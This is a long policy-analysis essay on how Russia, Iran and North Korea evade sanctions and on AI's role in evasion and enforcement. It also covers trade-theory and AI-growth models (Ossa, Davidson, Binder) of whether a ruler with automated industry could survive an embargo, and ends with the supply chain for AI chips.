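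EU members haven't agreed to give the reserves to Ukraine either. Belgium feared it would bear most of the financial risk, and in late 2025 the members chose a conventional €90 billion loan instead, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Izvestia reported that they still disagreed about seizing the assets. Ukraine has received some of the income from the assets, and Belga reports that €6.6 billion has been paid to the EU for this purpose since February 2024. At the end of June 2026, Euroclear still held €202 billion connected with sanctioned Russian assets, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

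### Paying without SWIFT

SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022 and three more in June, as EU law required. The EU left Gazprombank connected so that member states could keep paying for gas, which protected the export income Russia most needed.

The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) compares sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks using records from TARGET2, the system that settled large euro payments. It found that a bank's payments almost stopped once it lost access to SWIFT or had its funds frozen. A bank that had lost only SWIFT could still send instructions by secure fax, but its European correspondents probably didn't think the business was worth the trouble. The study covers only euro payments and does not examine evasion.

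Russia and China had already built alternative payment networks. Russia's SPFS, which dates from 2014, carries payment messages, while China's CIPS, opened in 2015, also settles payments in yuan. Nölke notes in *Infrastructural Geoeconomics* that Iran joined SPFS in 2022. But both networks work only if banks at the other end are willing to use them, and when Russia invaded Ukraine, only one Chinese bank belonged to SPFS.

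Russia has also moved much of its trade into roubles. In the last quarter of 2025 roubles accounted for 59 per cent of export receipts and 55 per cent of import payments, according to the Bank of Russia. Currencies of the countries that Russia calls unfriendly, including the dollar and the euro, made up 12 and 13 per cent respectively. A foreign company can spend roubles on little except Russian goods, so this works best with countries that buy a lot from Russia. In 2025, 78 per cent of Russia's exports went to Asia.

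Some Russian traders pay in cryptocurrency. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $93 billion of transactions in A7A5, a rouble-backed token from Kyrgyzstan, in less than a year, though the total includes the same money each time it moves. More sellers accept tokens tied to the dollar, but their issuers can freeze them. In March 2025 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million of its tokens at Garantex, a Russian exchange, which then suspended its services.

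Secondary sanctions, which penalize firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned target, have put the most effective pressure on these arrangements. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China "sometimes" stops payments and "does not behave like an ally", according to The Moscow Times (2025). *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) uses a trade model with many loopholes for evasion and finds that targeted secondary sanctions still impeded Russia's imports of critical technology.

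### What Russia's suppliers charge

Russia replaced much of what it could no longer buy from the West. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries that had not sanctioned Russia fully replaced the lost supplies of a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. But the prices of strategic imports rose by 122 per cent. The new suppliers were often countries whose goods are usually cheaper, so most of the increase came from exporters taking larger margins.

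In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) likewise found large price rises for sanctioned goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. In *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, Ma (2025) reports that the rise was nearly 90 per cent for goods from China. Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 per cent while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so each bearing cost about twice as much. Higher prices therefore account for part of the growth in trade between the two countries, which rose from $146.9 billion in 2021 to $254 billion in 2024.

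Russia pays even more for the goods that matter most to the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, examined 50 categories, from microelectronics to machine tools. They estimated that Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent in 2025, so an item that cost other buyers $100 cost Russia $400. This is hard to reconcile with the premium across all suppliers, which was below 50 per cent for most of the war even though China supplies about 75 per cent of these goods. KSE Institute (2026), which published the full study, warns that prices from individual exporting countries are volatile, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact premium. The value of Russia's imports of these goods has also fallen by more than half since 2022.

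OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* (2025) suggests that Iran, North Korea and China may supply Russia partly for ideological reasons, while Turkey and many others do it for profit. Turkish sellers charge Russia 25 to 55 per cent more than other customers for sanctioned goods.

All this has made the war more expensive, but Russia can still afford it. BOFIT expects Russia's economy to grow by about 1 per cent in 2026, down from 4.9 per cent in 2024, with a budget deficit of about 3 per cent of national income. Investment fell by 10 per cent in the first half of the year. BOFIT sees no sign of immediate collapse, partly because the war that began in Iran in late February raised oil prices. In a policy paper, Simola (2026) argues that sanctions alone are not enough and that Ukraine's defence needs continuous financial and material support.

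### Iran and the Chinese refiners

Iran has lost access to SWIFT twice. In 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which returned in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions unless it disconnected Iranian banks again. SWIFT did so, although EU law did not require it.

To keep trade with Iran going, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company that could offset payments for imports against payments for exports so that little money had to cross the border. It completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020 and did almost no business afterwards. Support from European governments was not enough to sustain Iran's trade, because most large European firms had too much American business to risk.

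Sanctions made even permitted trade with Iran difficult. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* describes shortages of food and medicine after Western exporters could not find banks to handle payments. More of the trade then went through middlemen in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Iran could not always use the money it earned from oil. From 2013, the United States let some countries keep buying Iranian oil only if they paid into local accounts, which Iran could use for little except buying those countries' goods. About $6 billion from such sales was still stuck in South Korea in 2023. Iran's use of its oil income from China is also limited, though less strictly. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that up to $8.4 billion of Iran's 2024 oil income had gone to pay Chinese companies for building projects in Iran.

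By 2025 China bought about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports, mostly through small independent refiners with little American business to lose. These refiners usually demanded a discount, which depended on what other oil they could buy. The discount was about $8 a barrel in late 2025, but IranOilGas Network's *Iranian oil discounts widen as Chinese teapots buying slows* put it at only $1 around June 2026, when war had disrupted supplies from the Gulf.

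In July Iran raised its exports under an interim peace deal with the United States, but the oil piled up at sea because the refiners had found cheaper crude from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). Iran depended more on this trade than its customers did.

The deal then broke down, and on 13 July the United States reimposed a naval blockade. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, report that by late August traders had fewer Iranian cargoes to offer and were asking much higher prices. Gnana (2026), in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, reports that China's imports of Iranian oil had nearly halved since the war began. Air strikes on Iran's energy industry and refiners switching suppliers explain part of that fall. Still, a blockade stops the cargo itself,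 so it works even if the buyer is willing and has found a way to pay.

### What North Korea sells and steals

In 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. SWIFT cut off the last North Korean banks on its network in March of that year. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 4.1 per cent in 2018 but grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024.

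Nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade is with China. In 2024 it bought $1.83 billion of goods from China and sold China $347 million of goods, many of them wigs and false eyelashes. It therefore had to cover the gap of almost $1.5 billion with money from elsewhere.

Some of it came from Russia, which needed ammunition. Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in 2024 that North Korea had supplied Russia with arms worth between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion, though outsiders don't know what Russia paid. Russia also sent oil. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that Russia delivered more than a million barrels between March and November 2024, at least twice the UN limit for a full year. In March 2024 Russia also used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to block the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches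 of the sanctions.

Theft provides much of the rest. Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole $1.34 billion of cryptocurrency in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. About three-quarters of the 2025 total came from one exchange, Bybit, in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. The UN panel reported that cyberattacks might bring in half of the country's foreign currency. A monitoring team that 11 governments set up after the veto estimated that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third in 2024.

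Theft is the main exception to the dependence on willing partners, because its victims don't have to agree to anything. But North Korea still needs someone to exchange the stolen cryptocurrency for money that a Chinese supplier will accept. American officials found that Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, had laundered at least $37 million from North Korean thefts, and in 2025 they cut it off from American banks. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that 69 per cent of the money was still traceable but only 4 per cent had been frozen.

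Theft on this scale can pay for a large share of a very poor country's imports. The $2.02 billion that Chainalysis counted as stolen in 2025 is more than North Korea's recorded imports from China in a year, but it would pay for less than three days of Russia's imports.

### What AI adds to evasion

North Korea also earns foreign currency by having its citizens take remote computing jobs under false identities. The 11-government monitoring team estimated that this brought in between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. Many seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The regime used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could employ, and AI has removed that limit.

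The scheme still depends on people abroad. An Arizona woman helped North Korean workers pass as US residents, and they earned more than $17 million from over 300 companies. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Foreign AI suppliers can also refuse service, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts it found, but a regime can avoid this by running a model that anyone may download.

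More capable AI could do the jobs without North Korean workers. It might also make the jobs worth much less, because an American company could buy the same work directly from an AI provider.

Google's security researchers have reported that North Korean hackers use AI to research cryptocurrency businesses and write messages to potential victims. These findings don't show how much of the stolen money the hackers got because of AI. The largest thefts may have depended very little on AI, since North Korean groups were stealing hundreds of millions of dollars a year before these tools were available.

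For ordinary trade, AI seems likely to replace a middleman's labour more easily than the middleman himself. It could find sellers, prepare documents and manage a network of front companies, but a bank still has to hold the account, a refinery has to take the oil, and their owners have to accept the risk of American penalties. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that higher margins account for most of the price increase, which suggests that labour is a small part of what Russia pays for evasion. If so, a ruler who automated all the paperwork would still pay most of the extra cost.

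AI might also lower the charge by finding many more potential partners and making them compete. This would help most with goods that many firms can supply, and less if only a few companies made the product or if all the buyers feared the same regulator.

### What AI adds to enforcement

Investigators use AI too. Park and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined several kinds of satellite data and trained a machine-learning model to recognise trawlers working in pairs. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018, many of which did not broadcast their positions. Over the two years, the vessels caught squid worth more than $440 million. The UN bans foreign fishing there because North Korea could earn money by selling the rights. Identifying the vessels did not stop them, because only China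 or another government able to police them could do that.

Machine learning can also pick out suspicious payments. In 2024 the analysis firm Elliptic and researchers at MIT and IBM trained a model on patterns of bitcoin transactions that criminals had used to launder money. They asked an exchange to check 52 cases where the model had traced suspected laundering to its customers. The exchange had already flagged 14 of those customers for links to money laundering, whereas it normally flags fewer than one account in 10,000. The test covered money laundering in general, and a skilled state might learn to avoid the patterns the model recognises.

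Better screening might even make some sanctions less painful. The cost of checks helped deter banks from processing lawful payments to Afghanistan, for example. If AI did most of those checks, banks could afford to process more lawful payments while catching more forbidden ones.

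## Models of an automated economy without foreign trade

A ruler who could do without imports would not need to evade sanctions. Hardly any modern country has tried to give up imports, and even Franco's Spain kept buying goods abroad, so estimates of the cost come from models. Trade economists have a standard formula for estimating it. Researchers who study AI have modeled economies in which machines do almost all the work, and some of these economies double in size every year. Nobody built the AI models to study embargoes, so their implications for a ruler under one depend heavily on what they assume about imports.

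### The price of autarky

In *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) proved that many trade models, despite different assumptions about firms and products, agree on how much income a country would lose by moving to autarky:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes on home goods, and ε, the trade elasticity, measures how easily home goods replace imports. (Arkolakis and colleagues write ε as a negative number, which doesn't change the result.) If ε is 5, buyers switch readily to home goods when imports become more expensive, so they can't have gained much from the imports. Losing imports hurts more if ε is 1, because buyers are then reluctant to switch.

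| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Income lost if ε = 5 | Income lost if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 50% |

In 2000 imports made up about 7 per cent of American spending. With trade elasticities between 5 and 10, the range that Arkolakis and colleagues take from earlier studies, ending all foreign trade would have reduced American income by only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, about as much as a mild recession does.

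That seems far too low. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) attributes the low estimate to the use of an average elasticity, which hides the few critical imports among the many that are easy to replace. Suppose a country spends 90 per cent of its money on ordinary goods with an elasticity of 5, and 10 per cent on critical goods with an elasticity of 0.2. It imports half of the critical goods and about 6 per cent of the ordinary ones, so λ is still 0.9 overall. Putting the average elasticity of about 4.5 into the formula gives a loss of 2 per cent. Applying the formula to each group separately and combining the results gives a loss of 30 per cent.

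Ossa did this with 470 manufacturing industries. The estimated American loss rose from about 4 per cent of income to 19 per cent. Japan would lose about 7 per cent, Britain 30 per cent and Hungary 54 per cent. Ossa reports these as gains from opening up to trade, which are larger percentages because they are measured against the lower income a country would have without trade. On average, the most important tenth of industries accounted for more than 80 per cent of the gains. Semiconductors were among the products with the fewest good substitutes.

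One estimate in Ossa's data implied that nothing could replace a certain kind of hand-woven rug. Ossa excluded the rugs, which would otherwise have made the estimated gains from trade infinite. A similar result would be harder to dismiss for a part that every robot needs. Ossa also covered only manufactured goods, and expected that adding fuels would raise the estimated gains further.

The elasticity is the parameter AI seems most likely to change. A country with unlimited engineers could design around a missing part, or learn to make it, more easily than one with a few hundred. If that raised the elasticity of the critical goods in the example from 0.2 to 1, the loss would fall from 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

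The share of home goods might fall before it rose, though, because a ruler who builds an AI workforce out of foreign chips and robots has to import more of the critical goods. If the country in the example imported nine-tenths of these goods instead of half, moving to autarky would cost it 69 per cent of its income.

The formula also takes the country's own productivity as given. If automation had already doubled income, a 30 per cent loss would still leave the country 40 per cent richer than before automation. But this helps the ruler only if the machines keep running without foreign parts. The formula doesn't show whether they would, because it compares an open economy with a closed one only after everybody has adjusted.

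### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson considers growth directly in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay about what happens once AI can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can use its output to build more factories, but it can't build more workers to staff them. With full automation it can build both. More output then buys more labour, which produces more output, and growth keeps getting faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

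Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

in which Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k sets the strength of the feedback. An economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY a year, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. On paper, output becomes infinite after 1/(kY0) years. A real economy would run into physical limits first.

Suppose a ruler has 25 of the world's 100 units of output, every other country joins a trading bloc against the ruler, and k is 0.0005.

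| Year | Ruler's output | Bloc's output | Ruler's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 10 | 29 | 120 | 19% |
| 20 | 33 | 300 | 10% |
| 25 | 36 | 1,200 | 3% |

By year 20 the output of the ruler's country has grown by a third, which may be plenty to pay for a police force. But the bloc's economy is now nine times as large, and the bloc could probably outspend the ruler on weapons by a similar margin.

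If the ruler started with 60 units against 40, the ruler's share would rise to 69 per cent by year 20. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter today. Davidson thinks leading in AI could plausibly take it past half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed half. On this reasoning, a usurper in most countries would fall further and further behind under a complete embargo, but one in the United States might end up with the larger bloc.

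A complete embargo is a strong assumption. Under sanctions, Russia and Iran kept trading with China, and Rhodesia kept trading with South Africa. If a ruler keeps one large trading partner, a model that compares his economy with those of the sanctioning countries should add the partner's output to his.

Davidson next raises the objection that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might briefly cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States began with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half afterwards and could then outgrow the rest of the world.

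The threefold cut is illustrative, and its effects depend on who bears it. A small country shut out by a large bloc loses nearly all its suppliers, while the bloc loses only one. If the ruler's output in the table fell from 25 to 8.3 while the bloc's stayed at 75, the ruler would have 3 per cent of world output by year 20, unless the missing industries came back. Davidson thinks a leading country would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. A ruler under embargo can't do this, because foreigners decide when the trade stops.

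Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. The leading country has to discover new technology, while others can take its products apart, train their models on its models' answers, or read what its companies publish. This would help a ruler whose country was behind, since an embargo stops goods more reliably than ideas. To prevent copying, the leading country's ruler would have to stop its firms from selling abroad. Davidson thinks a small group that had taken power in a coup might manage this, because obedient AI would give it unusual control over the economy. However, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* (2026) argues that countries behind the frontier will probably fall further behind, at least in the early years of automation.

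In a forum discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter argued that a big enough lead in AI would matter more than size. If AI made a country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers without comparable AI would still need months to take apart and copy each new product, which would be obsolete by then. A state as small as Israel might then outgrow everyone else. A lead in AI corresponds to a larger k in the equation. A ruler with 25 units would keep pace with a bloc of 75 if the ruler's k were three times the bloc's. If it were four times as large, the ruler would overtake the bloc after about 18 years.

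The commenter attached two conditions: the lead had to last for months or years, and the rest of the world had to refrain from attacking the small state or imposing a very strong embargo on it. The commenter expected the state to sell software, drugs and films abroad and spend the money on minerals and labour, so the plan depended on trade until the robot economy could support itself. The commenter thought an embargo might still fail, depending on how much industry and raw material the state needed to get started.

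Davidson replied that existing companies would have leverage too. ASML, for instance, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with whoever came second. The commenter expected the leader to get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or hiring away its suppliers. Foreigners could make a purchase difficult by freezing the ruler's money, but that would not make hacking any harder.

### An economy that builds its own workers

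Davidson's equation treats all output as a single good, but a country can't replace food with steel. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first of a series of posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead counts what each industry needs from the others. His figures come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys.

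To illustrate the method, suppose factories worth $100 produce $120 of goods a year. Production uses $50 of materials, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $10. The remaining $60 can go into building more factories, so the system can grow at 60 per cent a year and double in about 14 months. The calculation excludes human workers because Binder assumes the factories can build machines to do the workers' jobs.

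Binder does the same for 398 American industries at once. In each of them, output has to cover every use of the product:

x = Ax + Dx + K(dx/dt) + c + e

The list of outputs is x. Industries use up Ax in production and need Dx to replace worn-out capital, while K(dx/dt) goes into new capital. Households consume c, and foreigners buy e. Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate g, which leaves x = Ax + Dx + gKx. Only one value of g gives every industry a positive output, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to grow that fast.

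Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table assumes that factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
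| Household consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly slows growth. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot can work around the clock and replace about four full-time workers, and that one set of servers can handle the mental work of more than a hundred people. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times the computing power, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 11 months to 18.

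In this economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today. Construction rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and basic metals from less than 1 to 7 per cent. Binder repeats a simpler version of the calculation for 17 other rich countries and finds that most of their economies could double in one to two years.

Germany and the United States get similar results partly because size plays no role in Binder's method. If every industry needs the same inputs per dollar of output, an economy a hundredth as large grows just as fast. In Davidson's equation, by contrast, a country with a quarter of world output falls behind the rest. For the ruler of a small state, the choice between these two assumptions matters more than any detail in either model. Binder's assumption probably overstates how fast small states would grow, because a chip plant costs billions of dollars even if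 a country of five million people needs only a hundredth of its output.

No country has Binder's ideal mix of industries yet. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again. The first doubling would take that long because power stations need a lot of capital and today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Energy is a useful measure because every industry needs it.

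The estimated time for energy output to double depends on how many hours factories run, how long construction takes and how much people save. It is 2.4 years if factories run around the clock and construction has no delays, and between four and five years with realistic delays and savings. With a low savings rate and year-long delays, it is nearly seven years.

By these figures, a country without oil could still grow quickly. Binder finds that an economy running entirely on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, and one running on nuclear power in 17. Neither estimate accounts for construction delays or consumption.

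Binder thinks the military consequences could be large, because a state with few people but an automated industrial base could field more firepower than a populous state without one.

### Where the imports enter

Binder's first calculation assumes a closed economy that already has every industry it needs, so it does not really test autarky. The equation has no term for imports, so home industry has to supply every input that the tables record. If an American robot maker buys a foreign sensor, the model in effect treats the sensor as made by the American electronics industry at ordinary American cost, whether or not anyone in America knows how to make it.

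The later calculation, which produced the four-year figure, holds net exports fixed. Existing trade continues, and the country makes all additional goods at home. Factories can therefore keep using today's imports while they build machines to produce more of everything. An embargo would remove those imports at the beginning, when the country needed them most, and neither calculation models that loss.

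The model for the transition divides the economy into 71 industries, which are too broad to show whether a country can make the specific machines it needs. "Machinery" includes both simple pumps and the world's most complicated machine tools. A country that made only pumps would count as having a machinery industry and could expand it in the model as needed, even though making more pumps wouldn't help it make chip-printing machines.

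In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, readers disagreed about whether advanced chips would hold back growth. One thought that doubling chip production every year with current technology would be hard. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the calculation estimates how fast an economy already rebuilt for growth could expand, rather than today's economy. Binder conceded that the model might miss a chip shortage because it grouped chips into a larger industry.

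Chips' small share of costs is a reasonable answer to concerns about their price, but a weaker one to concerns about an embargo. A robot doesn't work without its controller, even if the controller accounts for only 1 per cent of the robot's price. Similarly, Ossa found that a small number of hard-to-replace products accounted for most of the cost of autarky.

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline* raises a related objection to a self-contained robot economy in the Australian outback. Nearly every product depends, directly or indirectly, on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples. To separate from the world, the robot economy would have to make almost all of them itself. A ruler who already governs an industrial country is better placed than someone starting in a desert, because the country already makes some of these staples, but it would still have to start making the others.

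Cheap machine labour might reduce the number of goods the country must import. In the same discussion, Binder reported that American production methods from earlier decades would allow faster growth than today's. Older factories used more workers and less machinery, which is an advantage if workers cost almost nothing. Older methods would also help a ruler under embargo, because a 1950s machine shop needs fewer parts that only a handful of foreign companies can make. This would work for steel, engines and artillery shells, but not for the chips that run the robots, because 1950s methods can't produce them.

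### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists think AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1 per cent to American output over ten years. If that is right, AI would do little to help a ruler under embargo, because the loss from autarky is often larger than 1 per cent even in the simple formula.

Binder objects that Acemoglu's forecast essentially froze AI at its 2023 level for a decade. Systems have since gone well beyond that level, and by 2026 they were writing most of the code at leading AI companies and proving long-open theorems. More generally, Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. That may be correct, but it is a view about technology, on which economists have no special authority.

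Some people who take advanced AI seriously also expect slower growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* expects AI to speed up science and technology considerably, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude below those of writers who expect explosive growth. It criticises the growth theory behind their estimates.

Another common argument is that some tasks will be hard to automate and will hold back the rest of the economy. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That may hold for tasks anyone can learn, but not for a task that only a few hundred engineers at a foreign company can do, if the company's government won't let them do it.

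Political choices could also slow growth. Binder thinks regulation would only delay the build-out, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer. To stop the build-out, governments would have to keep every other country from developing or importing the necessary robots and AI systems. Binder expects this form of embargo to fail because someone would always want to sell.

Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the input-output tables give good reason to think that factories could reproduce quickly if machines could do all the work in them, but don't show when machines will be able to do that work.

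Fast growth also doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. A country could double its output of steel and electricity every year and still lack one kind of bearing. Another could grow slowly while learning to make a thousand new products, as Rhodesia's manufacturers did in the 1960s. Withstanding an embargo depends on how many different goods a country can make, while the growth models mostly measure how much it makes of each. So even if the economists are right about growth, AI might still help a ruler by supplying the know-how to make missing goods in small quantities at high cost.

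### From the start of an embargo to self-sufficiency

The ruler is most exposed after imports stop and before the country can replace them. The models treat this period very differently.

| Model | Does trade stop? | What happens in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arkolakis and colleagues; Ossa | Yes, completely | Nothing, because they compare economies that have already adjusted |
| Davidson | Suddenly or gradually | Output might fall to a third, then recover quickly |
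| Binder, maximum growth | Yes, from the start | Nothing, because the country already has every industry |
| Binder, transition | No, present trade continues | Energy output doubles in about four to five years |

The estimate of four to five years is probably a lower limit for a ruler without imports, because it assumes that all the technology for full automation exists and that today's imports continue. The period begins only when AI and robots can do all the work, and a coup may come well before then.

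How long the country can last without imports depends on its stocks and how fast it uses them. Suppose a ruler has a million robots, a fifth of them need a new foreign-made controller each year, and 600,000 controllers are in stock. If the number of robots stays the same, the stock lasts three years. If the ruler doubles the robot workforce every year, every new robot needs a controller too, and the stock runs out in less than seven months. Expanding the workforce more slowly makes the stock last longer, but it also takes longer to build the industries that would make the stock unnecessary.

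A simplified version of the transition model suggests which kind of pressure would cause the most delay. Suppose the ruler starts with no automated industry, invests a share s of national income in it every year and reinvests everything it produces. The automated industry grows by itself at rate g and needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. It becomes as large as the old economy after

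T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s) years.

With κ at 3, the results are as follows.

| Share of income invested (s) | Growth rate of automated industry (g) | Years until it matches the old economy |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| 13% | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| 13% | 0.1 | 12.0 |

Cutting investment to a thirteenth only about doubles the wait, because an industry that copies itself soon outgrows the initial investment. Slowing the copying does more harm. If the robots need a part that the country can neither make nor buy, copying stops once the stock runs out, however much the ruler invests. Freezing a ruler's reserves would therefore probably matter most before the automated industry exists, when the ruler has to buy the first machines abroad. After that, withholding a few critical parts should do more damage than withholding money.

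The ruler would also still need human workers during the interval. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to direct people at first, which may raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully robotic factories would then take over and copy themselves about once a year. Binder likewise thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. A ruler who had expected to do without human workers might therefore have to rely on them for several more years. They could strike, and an embargo would make it harder to pay them with anything they valued.

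Foreign governments would gain something from delaying the ruler even if the ruler eventually became self-sufficient. Davidson's worry that refusing to sell AI would only cause delay matters less when economies grow this fast. If other countries were doubling their output every 14 months, an embargo that held the ruler back by three years would leave the ruler's economy about a sixth as large, relative to theirs, as it would otherwise have been. If they were growing at 2 per cent a year, the same delay would leave it only 6 per cent smaller.

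A regime could hold out for several years. Haiti's junta lasted three years under sanctions and Rhodesia's government fourteen, even though neither could expect to become self-sufficient. But both kept getting foreign goods through neighbours and smugglers, and diesel is much easier to smuggle than the equipment for a chip plant.

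## What a ruler with advanced AI would still have to obtain abroad

A ruler who relied on AI would probably find the chips it runs on harder to replace than any other import. No country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself. American companies design the best ones but pay foreign companies to make them. China is trying to make its own, because the United States restricts what it can buy.

### How an AI chip is made

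Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes an AI chip as a package of several pieces of silicon. A logic die does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) store data and deliver it fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Both sit on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

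The work passes through several countries:

1. Nvidia or another company designs the chip, usually in the United States.
2. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. No other company makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print the finest patterns.
3. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints the logic dies. It coats the silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. Japan makes about 90 per cent of the world's supply.
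4. Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, produce the HBM.
5. TSMC or another packaging company mounts the logic and memory on the interposer.

| Step | What the United States lacks | What China lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Very little | Chips as fast as Nvidia's, and software as mature |
| Lithography | A maker of EUV machines | Access to EUV machines |
| Fabrication | Most of the advanced factories it needs | Factories as advanced as TSMC's |
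| Memory | Most of the HBM it needs | Enough HBM, and the latest generations of it |
| Packaging | Most of the capacity it needs | Experience with very large packages |

TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, but the United States will still have only about 28 per cent of leading chip manufacturing by 2032, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*.

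Chips are only one of many imports that the United States would struggle to replace. In *Building a more resilient industrial base may require $2 trillion in investment*, Kutcher and Singhal (2026) describe a study of 5,000 products from almost 350 industries by their employer, the consultancy McKinsey. For each product, McKinsey calculated how much American production would have to grow to replace imports. Aircraft makers could replace imports with their existing capacity. But for about half of the most sensitive goods, which include semiconductors and data-centre servers, capacity would have to grow at least fivefold. For example, a country that makes only 20 of every 100 servers it uses would need five times its current production to make them all.

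McKinsey estimates that removing the most critical dependencies could take about $2 trillion of investment, which is about 6 per cent of a year's American output, according to Axios' *What it would take to rebuild U.S. manufacturing might*. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises the kind of companies that would do the building, but if its estimate is even roughly right, money would not be the main obstacle. A ruler who invested 13 per cent of national income a year, as in the previous section's example, would spend $2 trillion in less than six months.

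Kutcher and Singhal think funding may be easier to find than skills, infrastructure and energy. Advanced AI might supply many of the skills. The ruler would still need machines that only foreign companies know how to make, and time to build factories and power stations.

### China's forced self-sufficiency

China is the best test of whether a large industrial country can make its own AI chips under pressure. American export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, and in December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, now relies mostly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as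 many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. On this measure Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

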